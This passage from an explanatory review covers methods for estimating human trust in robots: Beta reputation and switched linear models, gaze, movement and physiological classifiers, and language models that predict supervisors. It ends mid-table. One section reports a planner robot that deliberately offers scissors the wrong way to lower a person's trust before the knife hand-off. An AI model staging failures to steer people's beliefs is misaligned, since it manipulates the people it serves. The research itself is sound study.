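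If someone's trust falls further after a failure than it rose after a success, that doesn't prove they give failures more weight. Guo and Yang have better evidence because they estimated the weights for successes and failures separately, and the weight for failures was larger for most participants. Similarly, OPTIMo's example participant lost 39 per cent more trust in each step of a continuing failure than they gained in each step of good work.

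### The test with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on the 39 people in the drone experiment. They treated each participant in turn as a new supervisor and the other 38 as people who had already worked with the drones. They used the earlier supervisors' ratings to find which starting counts and weights were common. The new supervisor then rated her trust after each of the first 10 trials and after every tenth trial after that. With each new rating, the program revised its estimate of her starting counts and weights. Between ratings, it only counted successes and failures.

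The Beta model's average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. To put the models on equal terms, Guo and Yang gave all three only the robot's performance. OPTIMo therefore ran without the information that made it distinctive, which was the supervisor's behaviour, including interventions. The result supports the Beta model's way of handling performance, but it can't show that performance alone is a better guide to trust than performance and interventions together.

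Neither Xu's comparison nor Guo and Yang's included the simplest baseline, which assumes that trust hasn't changed since the last rating. It might have done about as well as the methods tested in the drone experiment, because most participants' trust varied at first and then settled.

Asking for ratings more often improved the estimates more than lengthening the initial period of constant ratings. The average error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the initial period from 5 trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. A designer who can ask a supervisor for 20 ratings should therefore probably spread most of them over the shift.

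The Beta model doesn't use the supervisor's behaviour, so in Brooks and Szafir's terms it is open-loop. It assumes that the outcome of each task is known immediately and is either a success or a failure. If the supervisor spots a threat that the drone missed, she will count a failure while the program records a success, and the program gets no sign of the disagreement until her next rating.

The model fit some participants poorly. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. Those they called Bayesian decision makers had trust that changed with the drones' performance and then settled. The disbelievers reported very low trust almost all the time, and the oscillators' trust kept swinging up and down. Guo and Yang used the model's own error as one of their two sorting measures, so the oscillators are partly defined by how badly the model predicts them.

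### Following trust within a task

The original Beta model changes its estimate only when a task ends. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues built a version that also updates the estimate during the task. Their robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A person first demonstrated the task by guiding the arm by hand. A neural network learned a reward function from these demonstrations, which gave each of the robot's steps a score between −1 and 1.

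A score above a threshold counts as a success and adds 3.79 × the score to *α*. A lower score counts as a failure and adds 4.54 × exp(the size of the score) to *β*. The program discounts older counts, so old events gradually lose influence. Dagdanov and colleagues note that the larger weight for failures agrees with earlier findings. The exponential makes the asymmetry much stronger than the two weights alone suggest. A step that scores 0.5 adds 1.9 to *α*, while one that scores −0.5 adds 7.5 to *β*.

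Those weights came from one participant, a 25-year-old man with technical experience working with robots, who rated his trust on a seven-point scale after each task. Over five test tasks, the new version's estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for a version that counted only whole tasks. The new version was less accurate than the whole-task version in the first two tests and more accurate in the last three, when he reported high distrust.

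A test with one person is very weak evidence about other people. The participant also gave no ratings during the tasks, so there was nothing to check the estimates within a task against, although these were the purpose of the new version. In the first test, for example, estimated trust fell from 16 per cent to below 10 per cent halfway through and ended at 21 per cent. These changes are plausible, but he gave his only rating at the end.

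### Separate rules for good and bad spells

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a switched linear model, in which trust follows one rule when the robots are doing well and another when they are doing badly. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm that flew in a ring and searched for 30 survivors in a square region 50 kilometres on each side. The supervisor set the size of the ring. A wider ring searched faster but made it harder to confirm that the swarm had found somebody.

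Participants also did two-digit subtractions in a chat box, so they couldn't watch the swarm all the time. A 14-question survey before each session set the starting level of trust. During the session, participants raised or lowered that level in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting.

The model measures performance by comparing recent results with earlier ones:

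performance = recent rate of finding survivors − half the average rate since the start

Suppose the swarm has found 18 survivors in 10 minutes, an average of 1.8 a minute. The standard is half that, or 0.9 a minute. If the swarm has found two survivors in the last two minutes, its performance is +0.1. If it has found only one, its performance is −0.4, and the model switches to the rule for bad spells.

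This definition captures the idea that people judge a robot by what they have come to expect of it, but it has odd consequences. A swarm that finds survivors at a steady rate always scores above zero, however slow it is, while one that has found most of the survivors will eventually score below zero, even if it is searching as well as ever. The score also depends partly on the supervisor, because her choice of ring size affects how many survivors the swarm finds.

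Trust then changes as follows:

next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × performance + *G*

*A* sets how much of the current trust carries over, *B* sets how strongly performance affects trust, and *G* is a constant term. Each has one value for negative performance (the loss mode) and another for zero or positive performance (the gain mode). Extra rules at the ends of the scale keep trust between 0 and 100 per cent. Williams and colleagues also tried a version that used the last two levels of trust, but its predictions hardly differed.

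They fitted the model to individuals, to all participants together, and to three clusters of people with similar values of *A*:

| Cluster | Share of people | *A*, loss / gain | *B*, loss / gain | *G*, loss / gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 0.998 / 0.997 | 24.2 / 8.9 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 0.988 / 0.997 | −2.7 / −4.8 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| Optimistic | 8% | 0.996 / 0.971 | 202 / 114 | 0.46 / 2.04 |

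The ambivalent cluster is the best evidence for separate rules. Its values of *A* are almost the same in both modes, but a shortfall in performance affects trust 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus, a difference that a model with a single rule would not capture.

### What the clusters mean

The pessimistic cluster is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues describe its members as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, because *A* is lower in the loss mode. But *B* is negative in both modes, so trust falls as performance improves.

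If a member of this cluster has a trust level of 50 per cent when the search stalls, the first and last terms of the formula give 0.988 × 50 + 0.93, or about 50.3. The performance term raises trust a little further, because a negative coefficient multiplies a negative performance. The model therefore predicts that this person's trust will rise while the robot performs badly. Only someone who starts above about 78 per cent could lose trust.

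It seems unlikely that a third of supervisors trust a swarm more when it stops finding people. The negative numbers are small compared with those of the other clusters, so perhaps these participants' reports had little to do with how many survivors the swarm found. The label "pessimistic" describes the pattern in *A* but is misleading about how the whole model behaves.

The number of clusters is also partly a choice. Williams and colleagues chose three because larger numbers produced clusters of only one person. Their percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, for a total of 49, which is two fewer than took part. The optimistic type consists of only four people, so it may not reappear in another group.

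### Whether the clusters predict better

Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. The model for the whole population had the largest maximum error. More surprisingly, the pessimistic and optimistic cluster models had lower maximum errors than the individual models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its training data that don't recur. People's trust responded differently in the two sessions, and a cluster model should be less sensitive to one person's peculiarities because it uses data from several people.

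That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it because the researchers compared only the largest error for each type of model. For the optimistic cluster, that is the largest error among about four people, while for the individual models it appears to be the largest among everybody. The largest error in a small group is usually smaller than the largest in a big one, even if the models are equally good. A fairer test would apply the individual and cluster models to the same people and compare their average errors.

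The paper also concludes that the population and cluster models make it possible to predict the trust of unknown individuals in real time. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone in the test had also supplied training data, and their first session had determined which cluster they belonged to. Guo and Yang's method of leaving out one person at a time would have come much closer to showing it.

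### A new supervisor and a sudden fault

The three kinds of model differ in what they need when a supervisor starts work. OPTIMo needed five sessions of the supervisor's button presses and ratings before its test began. The Beta model needed only ten ratings from her, but it relied on 3,800 ratings from other people who had used the same drones. A cluster model would need a way to assign her to a cluster, and Williams and colleagues suggest this may be easier than fitting a model to her alone.

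A questionnaire might provide a first guess at a supervisor's type. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two types did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three types among 130 people, and the types differed in expectations and in traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. However, only 14 of the 130 were oscillators, and the differences between group averages may be too small to classify one person reliably.

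The models also react at different speeds if the robot suddenly gets worse. If our supervisor with the weights of 1 and 3 has seen a detector succeed 90 times and fail 10 times, her estimated trust under the Beta model is 0.74. If haze then causes four failures in a row, the estimate falls only to 0.68. The same four failures on her first day would have lowered it from 0.60 to 0.27. A real supervisor might well decide after four failures that something is broken. Guo and Yang assumed constant reliability and list this as a limitation. The discount in Dagdanov and colleagues' version should help because it reduces the influence of old successes.

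OPTIMo would respond to the haze within seconds if the detector registered its own failures. Otherwise, OPTIMo could still respond once the supervisor took over. The switched model responds more slowly to a change because the cluster versions average the swarm's finds over the last 90 or 120 seconds.

The switched model estimates trust as a single number, with no indication of how wrong it might be. The Beta model produces a probability distribution, but the distribution narrows as events accumulate, whether or not the estimate is right. In the earlier example, its standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.08 after the first 15 events. Dagdanov and colleagues report this narrowing as a limitation of their version, which adds as many as 20 events for every task.

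OPTIMo's estimate can have two separate peaks, for example when the robot keeps failing but an inattentive supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained". Xu recommends following the average of the estimate, because the location of the highest peak can jump. But a robot that chooses its actions from the average can act on a level of trust that the supervisor is unlikely to have. Suppose a drone is 80 per cent reliable, and OPTIMo gives a probability of 0.6 that the supervisor's trust is 0.95 and 0.4 that it is 0.45. The average is 0.75, so with a tolerance of 0.10 the drone would treat her trust as calibrated, even though she either overtrusts it by 0.15 or undertrusts it by 0.35.

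## Estimating trust from gaze, movement and physiology

If OPTIMo puts a supervisor's trust at either 0.95 or 0.45, her gaze might help the drone's program tell which is right, without her having to answer a question or touch the controls. Suppose that at any given moment the probability that she is looking at the drone's display is 0.2 if her trust is 0.95, and 0.6 if it is 0.45. The program starts with a probability of 0.6 that her trust is 0.95. If it checks at three well-separated moments and finds her looking at the display each time, that probability falls to 0.05.

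Researchers want to estimate trust from gaze, movement and physiology because these signals are available all the time, while ratings interrupt the work and interventions are rare when a robot is doing well. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) points out that people also can't easily control their physiology, which could matter if a supervisor wants to hide her doubts about a new robot from her employer.

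But the 0.2 and the 0.6 have to be right for this supervisor. If she watches a drone more when she trusts it, the program will move its estimate the wrong way.

### What the signals might show

The usual assumption is that people watch a machine less when they trust it more. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025) explains that a factory worker who trusts a robot partner may spend less time observing it and turn to other tasks. Some evidence for this comes from driving. According to *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who reported less trust in an automated car checked on it more often.

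Someone who trusts a robot arm might also start their own part of the job promptly, work close to the arm and match its speed. The wide detour around the arm that Brooks and Szafir describe is a similar signal, but of distrust. Researchers disagree about how uneasy people behave. In some studies, people who were uncomfortable with a robot moved around more, and in others they froze until it had finished.

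Brain and skin measurements might show that a person has reacted to a robot's error before the person does anything about it. Skin conductance rises with arousal, so a jump when the robot does something unexpected could be a sign of distrust, or of surprise at an error without any change in trust.

### Pouring chemicals with a robot arm

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tried to predict trust from movement alone. Fourteen students and researchers worked with a robot arm to mix what they believed were hazardous chemicals but was actually coarse salt. On a cue, each participant lifted one beaker to the pouring point and held it there while the robot brought a second beaker and poured.

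Each participant did this 16 times, and the robot moved differently each time. It took between 5 and 10 seconds to reach the pouring point, kept 52 to 65 cm from the person's body, and poured from a height of 26 to 40 cm. From the second pour on, the participant compared the latest movement with the best one so far and chose the one that increased their trust more. An algorithm used these choices to pick the next movement. The 14 participants made 15 comparisons each, which gave the researchers 210 samples.

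A classifier then predicted each choice from six indicators. For each indicator, the program took the average over the latest pour and subtracted the average for the movement the person had preferred until then. This table lists the indicators and shows how they related to the choices of the group as a whole.

| Indicator | What it measures | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Gap between the start of the robot's movement and the person's, as a share of the robot's movement time | Clear decreases and large increases both counted against the new movement |
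| Attention to the task | How directly the head faces the pouring area | Large decreases favoured the new movement |
| Speed match | How closely the hand's speed follows the robot's | A closer match favoured the new movement |
| Displacement | How far the head moves from its starting position | More movement favoured the new movement |
| Predictability | Smoothness of the robot's movement | No consistent effect |
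| Legibility | How wide the curves in the robot's path are | No consistent effect |

The program estimated attention from a motion-tracking system that recorded the position and direction of the head. It tilted the head's direction by ten degrees to approximate gaze, then measured the angle between the estimated gaze and the pouring area. For example, if the area has a radius of 20 cm and is 60 cm away, a person whose estimated gaze is within about 11 degrees of its centre has an attention score of 1, and a person whose gaze is more than 25 degrees off has a score of 0. The researchers also measured attention to the robot's gripper but dropped this measure because it largely duplicated attention to the task.

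Campagna and colleagues used SHAP values to divide each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. Reaction time and attention to the task contributed most. The group results are consistent with the ideas that people watch a robot less when they trust it and that they freeze when they are uneasy.

The researchers show results separately for two participants, and attention to the task had opposite effects on the classifier's predictions for them. The classifier predicted a preference for the new movement when participant 14 paid less attention and when participant 6 paid more. Attention was among the two most important indicators for both. A shorter reaction time counted towards the new movement for both participants, although clear decreases counted against it in the group.

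Campagna and colleagues plan to combine the indicators into a continuous trust score. If higher attention lowered the score for everyone, as the group's results suggest, participant 6's score would fall when that person's trust was probably rising. They propose to set the weights for each person, but the robot would then need a series of comparisons from every new supervisor before it could estimate trust without asking.

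### What the 84 per cent measures

The best classifier combined the votes of three others and predicted 84.07 per cent of the choices correctly. This is good for an unobtrusive method, but the result has several weaknesses.

The classifier predicts a preference between movements, not a level of trust, as Campagna and colleagues acknowledge. A participant whose trust is 0.2 with one movement and 0.3 with another gives the same answer as one whose trust is 0.8 and 0.9, so a robot can't use that answer to compare the participant's trust with its own reliability. Participants may also have picked the movement that was more comfortable or wasted less time, even though the question was about trust.

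Some of the indicators also contain information about the robot's settings. Reaction time is expressed as a share of the robot's movement time, so a person who starts one second after the robot scores 0.2 if the robot takes 5 seconds and 0.1 if it takes 10. The predictability indicator depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the robot makes the same movement in half the time, the sum used to calculate this indicator becomes 32 times as large. The classifier could therefore infer the robot's speed and learn that most people prefer, for example, a quick pour. Campagna and colleagues suggest that people may have liked rapid, direct movements. Because the robot's speed is known without observing anyone, a useful comparison would be a classifier that receives only the three settings.

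The largest problem is the data. The researchers had 210 samples, which is few for this kind of learning, so they generated another 630. They drew each indicator's value at random from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the real values. They gave each synthetic sample the label most common among its five nearest real samples, then added more synthetic samples to balance the number with each label.

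The labels on the synthetic samples don't record choices that anyone made. They are also easy to predict, because one of the three classifiers in the vote labels each sample according to its nearest neighbours, which is almost the same rule that created the synthetic labels. If the test data had the same mix as the whole set, at most a quarter of the test samples were real. With a quarter real, a classifier that got 90 per cent of the synthetic samples right and only 66 per cent of the real ones would score 84 per cent overall.

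Campagna and colleagues do not say that they kept synthetic samples out of the test data, or that they set the test data aside before creating the synthetic samples. If they created them first, some training samples got their labels from real samples in the test data. They kept the proportion of the two answers equal across the parts of the data but don't mention keeping each person's samples together, so the classifier may have been trained on samples from every test participant. They report that the indicators showed similar, though less distinct, trends without the synthetic samples, so the patterns in the table are probably not an artefact. However, the accuracy for a new supervisor could still be much lower than 84 per cent.

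### Brain waves and skin conductance

Classifiers of this kind go back to *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018). Akash, Hu and colleagues used EEG and skin conductance, and described their work as the first real-time trust sensor based on such signals. Participants sat at a computer and imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. In each trial, the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant chose "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

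The software cut the recordings made between each report and the participant's response into one-second windows, about 129 per person, and calculated 149 features for each window. The researchers tried two ways of choosing a smaller set of features, and trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 people they analysed. Accuracy averaged 71.22 per cent when the same 12 features were used for everyone. It averaged 78.55 per cent when features were chosen for each person, ranging from 62 to 100 per cent.

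Akash and colleagues labelled every window from the reliable block as trust and every window from the faulty block as distrust, regardless of what participants chose. They had checked the assumption behind these labels with several hundred people online, whose average responses followed the detector's reliability. But individuals can differ from the average. Someone who kept doubting the reliable detector would still be labelled as trusting it, and the classifier would learn that person's doubt as an example of trust.

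The order of the blocks is another problem. Some participants used the reliable detector first and others used the faulty one first, which normally cancels out order effects, but not when each classifier is trained on only one person's data. If a participant grew tired during the session, the classifier could tell the blocks apart by signs of tiredness. Neighbouring windows also overlapped by half, and the researchers assigned them to training and testing at random, so a test window could share half its signal with a training window.

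The 12 common features came from 33 of the participants, and the average accuracy for the other 12 people was 73 per cent. This shows that the same list of features can be used for other people. Each of those 12 people still had a classifier trained on their own recordings, so the result does not show that a classifier trained on one person would work for another.

Even the personal classifiers mistook about 27 per cent of the trust windows for distrust. Akash and colleagues considered this fairly harmless, because a system that used the sensor would try to increase trust. But the error is serious for a robot that is supposed to calibrate trust, because the robot would try to raise trust that was already high enough and could lead a well-calibrated supervisor to overtrust it.

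### Drivers and builders

Two later studies got better labels by asking people about their trust. Unlike Guo and Yang, however, neither reports testing its classifier on new people.

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* studies a task close to supervision. Its 59 participants sat in a desktop driving simulator while the car drove itself, and they could play Tetris on a tablet until the car requested a takeover. The car failed to issue necessary requests for some participants and issued unnecessary ones for others. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Missed requests lowered average trust to 5.6, compared with 8.0 without errors, but false alarms made no significant difference. The researchers left the false-alarm group's data out of the classifier they built to predict trust.

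The researchers counted ratings of 5 or more as trust and lower ratings as distrust. From heart rate, skin conductance and gaze, the classifier predicted 81.6 per cent of the labels correctly. But 1,745 of the 2,229 samples were labelled trust, so a program that always answered "trust" would have been right 78.3 per cent of the time. The paper's other figures imply that the classifier detected only about 31 per cent of the distrust samples. When the researchers used equal numbers of both labels, accuracy fell to 74.8 per cent, but the classifier detected about 70 per cent of the distrust samples. This version is more useful to a robot because a trust monitor has to detect distrust.

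More looks at the centre screen, which showed the road ahead, were associated with less trust, as is usually assumed. Skin conductance was higher when trust was high, which is harder to explain because an earlier study of text chat by Khawaji and colleagues had found the lowest values when trust was high and mental load was low. The researchers suggest that drivers who trusted the car were more absorbed in Tetris, in which case the sensor on the driver's foot was picking up their response to the game.

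*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025; a different Guo from the one behind the Beta model) describes an experiment in which 30 people took turns with an autonomous program to stack ten blocks with a robot arm. On their own turns, they steered the arm from a keyboard. They saw the blocks directly in the easy task, through cameras in the medium one, and through cameras with an inverted picture in the hard one. They answered questions about trust after every block, while sensors recorded signals from their hearts, skin and shoulder muscles.

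The classifier sorted trust into three levels with 81.1 per cent accuracy when it combined these signals with a measure of how unstable the stack was. The body signals alone gave 78.5 per cent and the stack measure alone gave 73.1 per cent, so a camera pointed at the blocks provided most of the combined accuracy without any sensor on the person.

Average trust was lowest in the easy task and highest in the hard one. People may have valued the robot's help more when their own turns were difficult, but their workload scores also rose with difficulty. A classifier that could detect only workload would therefore do well in this experiment, because the participants with the highest workload also tended to report the most trust. A drone supervisor who is working hard to steer through haze may trust the drone less, but the same classifier would rate her trust as higher.

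Guo and colleagues also assumed that trust stayed constant between one answer and the next, so all the three-second windows within a turn have the same label. They don't say whether they tested the classifier on people whose data wasn't used to train it. If windows from the same turn were used for both training and testing, the classifier could have labelled the test windows correctly by recognising which turn they came from, without detecting trust.

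*Investigating Electrodermal Activity for Trust Assessment in Industrial Human Robot Collaboration* criticises earlier work on skin conductance for relying solely on labels from people's answers, and treats unexpected robot movements as possible causes of a change in trust. But labels based on what the robot did have the same problem as the obstacle detector, because two people can see the same movement and draw different conclusions.

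### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

The classifiers reduce several signals to one label. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) kept the signals separate in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* and examined whether they changed together. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening, and the other half met a motionless one.

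Each man had three sessions with Pepper. A session began with four minutes of small talk about topics such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. In the first two sessions, Pepper's comments made sense. In the third, it interrupted, went off topic and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

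The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with fNIRS, took saliva samples three times to measure the hormone oxytocin, and gave the men a trust questionnaire after each session. They also counted how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's advice, a measure of reliance.

Reported trust and advice-taking both fell after the errors. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* gives the robot's influence score as 0.25 before the errors and 0.10 after. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* claims that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. The researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, make a weaker claim in their own article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026). They write that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive,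 but that the brain handled the errors differently in the two cases.

When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in parts of the brain that people use to reason about other minds, but this did not happen with the motionless Pepper. Oxytocin rose during both versions' errors, according to Drexel University. The men whose oxytocin was higher with the expressive Pepper trusted it less and took its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance in this setting, although it is better known for its role in bonding.

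The researchers also propose that closer coordination between two brain regions predicts more oxytocin, which predicts less trust, which in turn predicts less influence. They found this pattern only with the expressive robot, and they call the analysis exploratory. With about 25 men in each group, it should remain a hypothesis for now. The errors also came only in the third session, when the men had been in the laboratory longest. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses, some with the order varied, gave small but consistent support for the pattern.

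In the DT Next version of their article, they acknowledge that the study covered only young men and one model of robot, Pepper. The participants talked with Pepper and could ignore its advice, but they didn't supervise it and weren't responsible for its work. Its errors were bad manners and bad arguments. A person supervising a drone might respond differently when it flies into a tree.

### One marker, several meanings

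A program that treated rising oxytocin as a sign of bonding would have classified the men as warming to the expressive Pepper when they were losing trust in it. Treating rising oxytocin as a sign of falling trust could also mislead, because oxytocin also rose with the motionless robot, where Humanoid Guide reports no reliable link between oxytocin and trust.

Other research on oxytocin is mixed. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who spent time with the robot PARO, and those with the lowest levels at the end were the most willing to meet it again. The researchers think the participants relaxed, because oxytocin rises with stress and even an unfamiliar laboratory may raise it. That would fit the Pepper result, since being interrupted by a robot is stressful. But Vogt, Fehr and colleagues found that oxytocin increased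 trust in men who are not very trusting by nature (summarised by the University of Zurich, 2026). Both results could be right, because theirs concerns the hormone's effect on trust, while the Pepper study measured how the two varied together. Oxytocin alone would still not show whether a robot should raise or lower its estimate of trust.

Signals that are more practical for a drone to collect than saliva have the same weakness. They respond to states such as stress, effort or interest, whose relation to trust depends on the person and the job. More attention to the task went with more trust in one of Campagna's participants and less in another. The relation between skin conductance and trust changed direction between a text chat and a driving simulator.

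The common remedy is to combine several signals, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* accepts that no single signal is perfectly reliable. Combining them helps if their errors have different causes. Suppose that frequent glances at the drone's display and a raised pulse are each twice as likely when the supervisor distrusts the drone as when she trusts it. A program that starts with a 0.5 probability of distrust and treats the two signals as independent will raise it to 0.8. If the signals always occur together, the pulse adds no information, and the probability should be 0.67. If haze has made the flight so difficult that she would glance often and have a raised pulse whether or not she trusted the drone, neither signal is evidence of distrust, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

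## Language models as predictors of the supervisor

A glance at the drone's display can mean different things in haze and in clear air, and no engineer can list every such circumstance in advance. A language model may make that list unnecessary. It is a neural network trained to continue text written by people, so it has learned a good deal about how people behave. Some roboticists therefore describe a situation to a pretrained model and ask what the person in it wants, believes or will do.

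### From scene to prediction

Suppose the drone's detector has just missed a threat and now reports that the next sector is clear. The drone's software writes a prompt that describes the mission, the detector's recent successes and failures, and what the supervisor did after each one. The prompt ends with a question about whether she will (A) check the images herself or (B) accept the report. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so if A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.14, the software rescales them to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. The planner uses these numbers to decide, for example, whether to get the images ready for her. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, so the software can send camera frames instead of a written description of the scene.

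A zero-shot model makes predictions without any examples from the task. Specialised trust models such as OPTIMo and the Beta model need such examples. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) presents another specialised model, a Bayesian network that predicts how people will judge a navigating robot's competence and intention. Specialised models predict only what their designers built them to predict, whereas a language model can be prompted with almost any question. However, the language model's predictions are based on what people in general have written, not on data from people doing the job in question.

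### The first trust tests

*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) tested the idea with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and a smaller open model, FLAN-T5. One dataset contained 189 cases about household robots or driving. In each case, a person had rated their trust in the robot on three tasks, watched it attempt two tasks, and rated their trust again. The prompt contained the first ratings and a description of what the person saw, and the models had to predict the second ratings.

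The average error was 0.158 for text-davinci-003 and 0.159 for a model built specially for such data. FLAN-T5's error was 0.211, because it tended to repeat the person's first rating. Zhang and Soh suspected that their prompt looked like a set of worked examples with the answer already filled in. When they reworded the prompt, the error fell to 0.165.

FLAN-T5's first result also roughly shows how well a program could do by assuming that nobody's trust changes. Compared with that result, the error of text-davinci-003 was only about a quarter lower. Both models had the person's first ratings, so the test shows how well they predict a change in trust, not whether they can estimate trust without asking the person.

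The models did worse when the answer depended on distance. In a second dataset, people had judged whether a robot's actions in a living room were socially appropriate. Text-davinci-003's answers matched the majority's in 96 per cent of cases about carrying small objects, but in only 56 per cent about vacuuming and 52 per cent about mopping. Zhang and Soh took 56 of the failures where the robot would clearly have invaded someone's personal space and asked both models directly whether it would. Both were wrong every time. When text-davinci-003 had to reason step by step, it got 15 of the 56 right. One of its wrong answers gave the correct distances, with a person 0.53 metres away and a cleaning area extending 2 metres, but concluded that the robot would not intrude.

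### Passing the knife

Zhang and Soh also used text-davinci-003 in a planner. In a simulated table-clearing task, this planner did about as well as one with a purpose-built trust model. They then ran an experiment in which 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty kitchen utensils, and chose each time whether to let the arm pass the utensil or fetch it themselves. The arm could pass the spatula, whisk and scissors but always dropped the knife, for a 10-point penalty. The planner had this information, unlike the participants.

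One version of the robot always did its best, while the other used the language model's predictions to plan its actions. If a person had let the second version pass the first two utensils, it offered the scissors by the wrong end to lower that person's trust. Only 28 per cent of the second version's participants let it pass the knife, compared with 64 per cent for the first version, and the difference in average score was significant (p = 0.042).

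This is good evidence for taking trust into account, but weaker evidence for using a language model to do it. The comparison robot ignored trust, and a fixed rule to fail once before the knife might have worked as well. The planner also assumed that people who distrust the robot always take over, which treats trust and reliance as the same thing.

Some of the predictions were wrong. Five people fetched the whisk themselves, so the planner predicted that they wouldn't trust the robot with the knife and offered them the knife. All five let the robot pass it. They explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder. The language model's predictions had not accounted for the handles. Zhang and Soh concluded that language models are better suited to predicting choices between tasks, and that other models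 may be needed to handle shape and movement.

### A label that should not matter

A robot might also use a language model as a second-order model, to check how its behaviour will look to the supervisor before it acts. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 20 such situations. In one, a robot picks up a block that it could take to the left or the right, and steps left. They asked the model whether an observer would find this legible, meaning that it reveals the robot's goal. They also asked whether behaviour was what the observer expected, made the rest of the plan predictable, or hid the goal.

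GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people who read the same descriptions. Verma and colleagues then changed the descriptions in two ways. The first change added a label on the robot saying that it was not legible, and details that made the label irrelevant. GPT-4's accuracy dropped for all four kinds of question. The second change added a statement that the observer could not see the robot, which made "Can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 situations wrong.

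A stable model of the observer would include what she can see, so blocking her view should change the prediction, but a label she can't read should not. GPT-4 did the opposite in many cases, which suggests that it was matching a familiar pattern by answering "yes" when a definition of legibility was followed by a step to the left, regardless of who was watching.

The evidence has weaknesses. Asking whether the observer "would" find the plan legible could be read as asking what she would think if she saw it. When 20 people watched a blurred video of the block-carrying robot, 75 per cent answered "Can't say" and the rest answered "No", which is also defensible. GPT-4 also switched between yes and no when Verma and colleagues asked it the same question ten times, but the main result came from the setting with the most randomness, where switching is expected. The strongest evidence comes from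 the vision version of GPT-4, which reported that it could not see the robot acting in the blurred video but still answered the question about the observer incorrectly.

Newer models are harder to mislead in this way. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new versions of the trivial changes that had made GPT-3 fail, so that the models could not have memorised them, and found reasoning models consistently more robust. They attribute the gain to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Their tests were stories without robots, so it is uncertain how these models would do on Verma's situations.

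Small language models, which are the easiest to run on a robot, are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), a system built on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters performed best when prompted to compete against its own past behaviour, an instruction unrelated to the people in its path.

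### Reading an operator's intention from video

Vision-language models have done better at inferring goals than at judging what an observer can see. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to help people who steered a mobile robot by hand. One call to the model lists the person's plausible goals, and another picks the most likely one from recent images and movements. The software makes several such calls in parallel and offers to take over only if enough of them agree. The person then accepts or refuses.

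Thirteen people completed 89 per cent of their tasks with this system, 76 per cent without help, and 45 per cent with a system that used Bayesian goal inference. The Bayesian system relied on how close the gripper was to each object, so when someone carrying pasta passed near a box of sweetener, it inferred that they wanted to pour the pasta into the box. GPT-4o chose the pan. The vote among the calls also reduced false predictions, but the calls can still agree on a wrong one, because they all use the same model and can make the same mistake.

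In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared general models with one they had fine-tuned on recordings of robot arms. Each model received up to four moments from an action in progress and a list of completed steps, and predicted the current action and the mission it served. For example, a person who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate or hand it to somebody. The table gives results for predicting the mission. Similarity measures how close the prediction is in meaning to the correct label.

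| Model | Similarity to the correct mission | Correct mission among the ten closest labels |
|---|---|---|
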